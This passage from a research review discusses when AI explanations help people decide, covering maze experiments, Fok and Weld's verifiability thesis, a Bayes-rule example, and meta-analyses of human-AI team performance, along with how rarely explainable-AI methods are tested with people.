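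The account also predicts that people will rely less on the AI when more is at stake. If the reward rises to 40, solving a large maze alone is worth 34 and accepting the suggestion is worth 32. In another experiment, 114 people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In a final experiment, people could give up part of their pay for an explanation. They valued marked routes more than written ones, and valued them more in medium mazes than in small ones.

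An awkward consequence follows from the formulas. Checking is better than accepting only if

$$c<(1-a)(R-s)$$

For the large maze, the limit is 0.8, so a check that takes 0.5 units of effort is worth making. If the AI were right 98% of the time, the limit would fall to 0.08, and the same marked route would no longer be worth checking. As models improve, people will stop checking explanations unless the explanations become easier to check or mistakes become more serious. The information overload suspected in the apartment experiments would add to the effort of checking.

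The maze task favours explanations because the researchers designed the routes so that every wrong suggestion had a visible flaw. Real explanations rarely make errors so easy to see. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as SHAP give only a rough idea of what influenced a model and don't necessarily show people whether its prediction is correct.

### Checking an answer and checking its reasons

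Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) generalize from this difference. They argue that an explanation helps a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They compare the useful cases to a class of computer science problems that take very long to solve but whose solutions are quick to check. Finding a way through a large maze is slow, but anyone can follow a marked route and check that it crosses no walls.

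A list of feature weights doesn't usually allow such a check. A SHAP chart for a suspicious payment might show that a new device and a foreign address raised the score. An analyst can confirm both facts, but the alert may still be false, because honest customers also buy new phones and travel abroad.

Whether a person can verify an AI's answer depends on the task as well as the explanation's format. Fok and Weld give two examples in which an AI explains its answer by highlighting text. Asked where Albert Einstein was born, the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that names the town, which is enough to verify the answer. In the other example, the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A person has to read the rest of the review to find this out, and by then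 they have done the task themselves.

Even in a maze, checking a suggested route may show only whether that route works. If it crosses a wall, it is wrong, but another route to the same exit may exist. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid route to one of them does not answer it. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest routes to all three.

The thesis matters for general tests of explanations because much work on explanation methods aims at faithfulness, meaning that the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its output. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. A valid route proves that the exit is right even if the AI guessed the exit and a separate program drew the route afterwards. A list of a large model's weights is perfectly faithful but may be impossible to use as a check. Faithfulness still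 matters to someone debugging the model or predicting how it will behave on other cases.

As evidence, they list 29 tests from earlier studies, including several of the experiments on apartments, food, income and fraud. In all five tests where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, the person and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tests, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores.

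The match looks almost too good, and Fok and Weld made the judgements about verification themselves, some of which are debatable. For example, they class the explanations in the food experiment as feature importance that people could not use for verification, but participants could spot some of the AI's mistakes from those explanations. The list is a helpful summary of the literature, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies verifiability directly, as the maze experiments did.

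Fok and Weld also question the usual definition of over-reliance. Suppose two loan applications are identical, the AI recommends approving both, and only one borrower repays. By the usual definition, an evaluator who accepts both recommendations has relied on the AI appropriately for one loan and over-relied on it for the other, although nothing could have distinguished the two applications. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the person followed whichever of the two, human or AI, was more likely to be right given what was known at the time. When outcomes depend partly on chance, no explanation can help people detect every error.

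### A counterexample from lending

In *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment on loan evaluators, those who saw the algorithm's reasons were better at choosing which cases to override, apparently because they noticed when the reasons contradicted each other. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the thesis that explanations help only when they let people verify a prediction, because nobody can verify in advance that a borrower will repay.

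Fok and Weld allow for something like this. They describe verification as a matter of degree and accept that an explanation can reveal a serious flaw in the AI's reasoning. But they think this is rare, because an AI often makes a mistake for a plausible reason or gives a right answer for a bad one.

A person doesn't need proof to benefit from an explanation. It is enough for some feature of the explanation, such as contradictory reasons, to appear more often when the prediction is wrong. Calling that feature E, Bayes' rule gives

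$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid E)}{P(\text{right}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid\text{wrong})}{P(E\mid\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}$$

Suppose an algorithm is wrong 5% of the time, and its reasons contradict each other in 60% of its mistakes but only 10% of its correct recommendations. The first ratio on the right is then 6. When an evaluator sees contradictory reasons, the chance that the recommendation is wrong rises from 5% to 24%. It is still probably right, so overriding it automatically would be unwise, but the evaluator now knows which applications to check more closely.

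When an explanation is a valid route through a maze, the chance of a mistake falls to zero. An explanation that looks the same for right and wrong predictions has a ratio of 1 and gives no information about mistakes, however faithful it is. Most real explanations fall between these extremes, and the ratio depends on whether the reader knows enough to tell explanations of right predictions from explanations of wrong ones.

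### What the averages say

To rule out gains that come only from agreeing with a better AI, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used three datasets on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Teams of a person and an AI did better than either alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. People became more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. (This is a different Bansal from the co-author of the experiments on predicting a model's output.)

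The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers experiments with generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier analysis. AI agents search for papers, extract the results and update the analysis as new work appears.

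Both analyses express each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the team did about 2.3 points worse.

| | Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | *AutoAnalysis* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
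| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team compared with people alone (95% interval) | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team compared with the better of the two (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

So AI usually helps people, but a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. The figure of −0.35 comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few of these experiments also tested the AI alone.

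In the 2024 analysis, whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on the type of task and how people and AI divide the work. *AutoAnalysis*, by contrast, links explanations to larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). But that gain also rises when an explanation merely persuades people to agree with an AI that is better than they are, and the analysis doesn't report a matching gain over the better of the person and the AI working alone. *AutoAnalysis* describes this part of the work as exploratory. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

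Both analyses compare experiments or conditions that had explanations with others that did not. These may also differ in their tasks, participants and models, so neither analysis directly estimates the effect of adding an explanation. For example, if researchers tend to add explanations to harder tasks, the comparison could hide a real benefit. Pooling only experiments that isolate the explanation's effect would give a better estimate.

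An average also combines very different explanations, such as a marked route, a SHAP chart and a paragraph from a language model. If the first helps, the second does nothing and the third misleads, the average effect may be near zero and describe none of them. Overall performance can also hide harm that occurs when the AI is wrong, as it did in the diagnosis of moles.

Effects varied widely in the 2024 analysis. About 98% of the variation in how teams compared with the better of the person or the AI alone reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. One important difference was who was better at the task. Teams outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was better (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

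Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same design for several tasks. An AI and people sorted hotel reviews into real and fake, and also classified photographs of birds:

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, but people and the AI working together lost four points on reviews and gained nine on birds. The average, a gain of 2.5 points, would be a poor guide to either task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The verification thesis leads to a similar expectation, because someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for checking the AI's answer.

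Explanations may also work better when participants get feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalyses the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and finds that most of the studies left out design features that would help participants learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Teams tended to do better than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, when participants received both feedback and explanations, and worse when they received explanations without feedback. The paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly, since studies with and without it may differ in other ways.

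The lending example makes this result plausible. Evaluators can't know that contradictory reasons are a warning sign unless they have seen how such cases turn out. Most experiments, including the later one with fraud analysts, never show participants those outcomes.

### How few methods researchers test with people

A meta-analysis can include only explanation methods that somebody has tested on people, and most papers propose methods without testing them this way. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested a test with people. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out.

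The true share is probably higher. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback". "Study" was not on the list, so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" or gave the number of participants. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five tested their methods with users. They also point out that even if their search had missed nine out of ten papers that did so, the share would still be only 7%.

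Counting every paper that tested explanations with people also makes the field look better than it is, because many of the 128 papers tested very little. Some asked participants only whether they found the method explainable, yes or no. Others asked them to choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one, with grammatical errors or faulty logic. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. A paper counts towards the 0.7% even if its participants had no decision to make.
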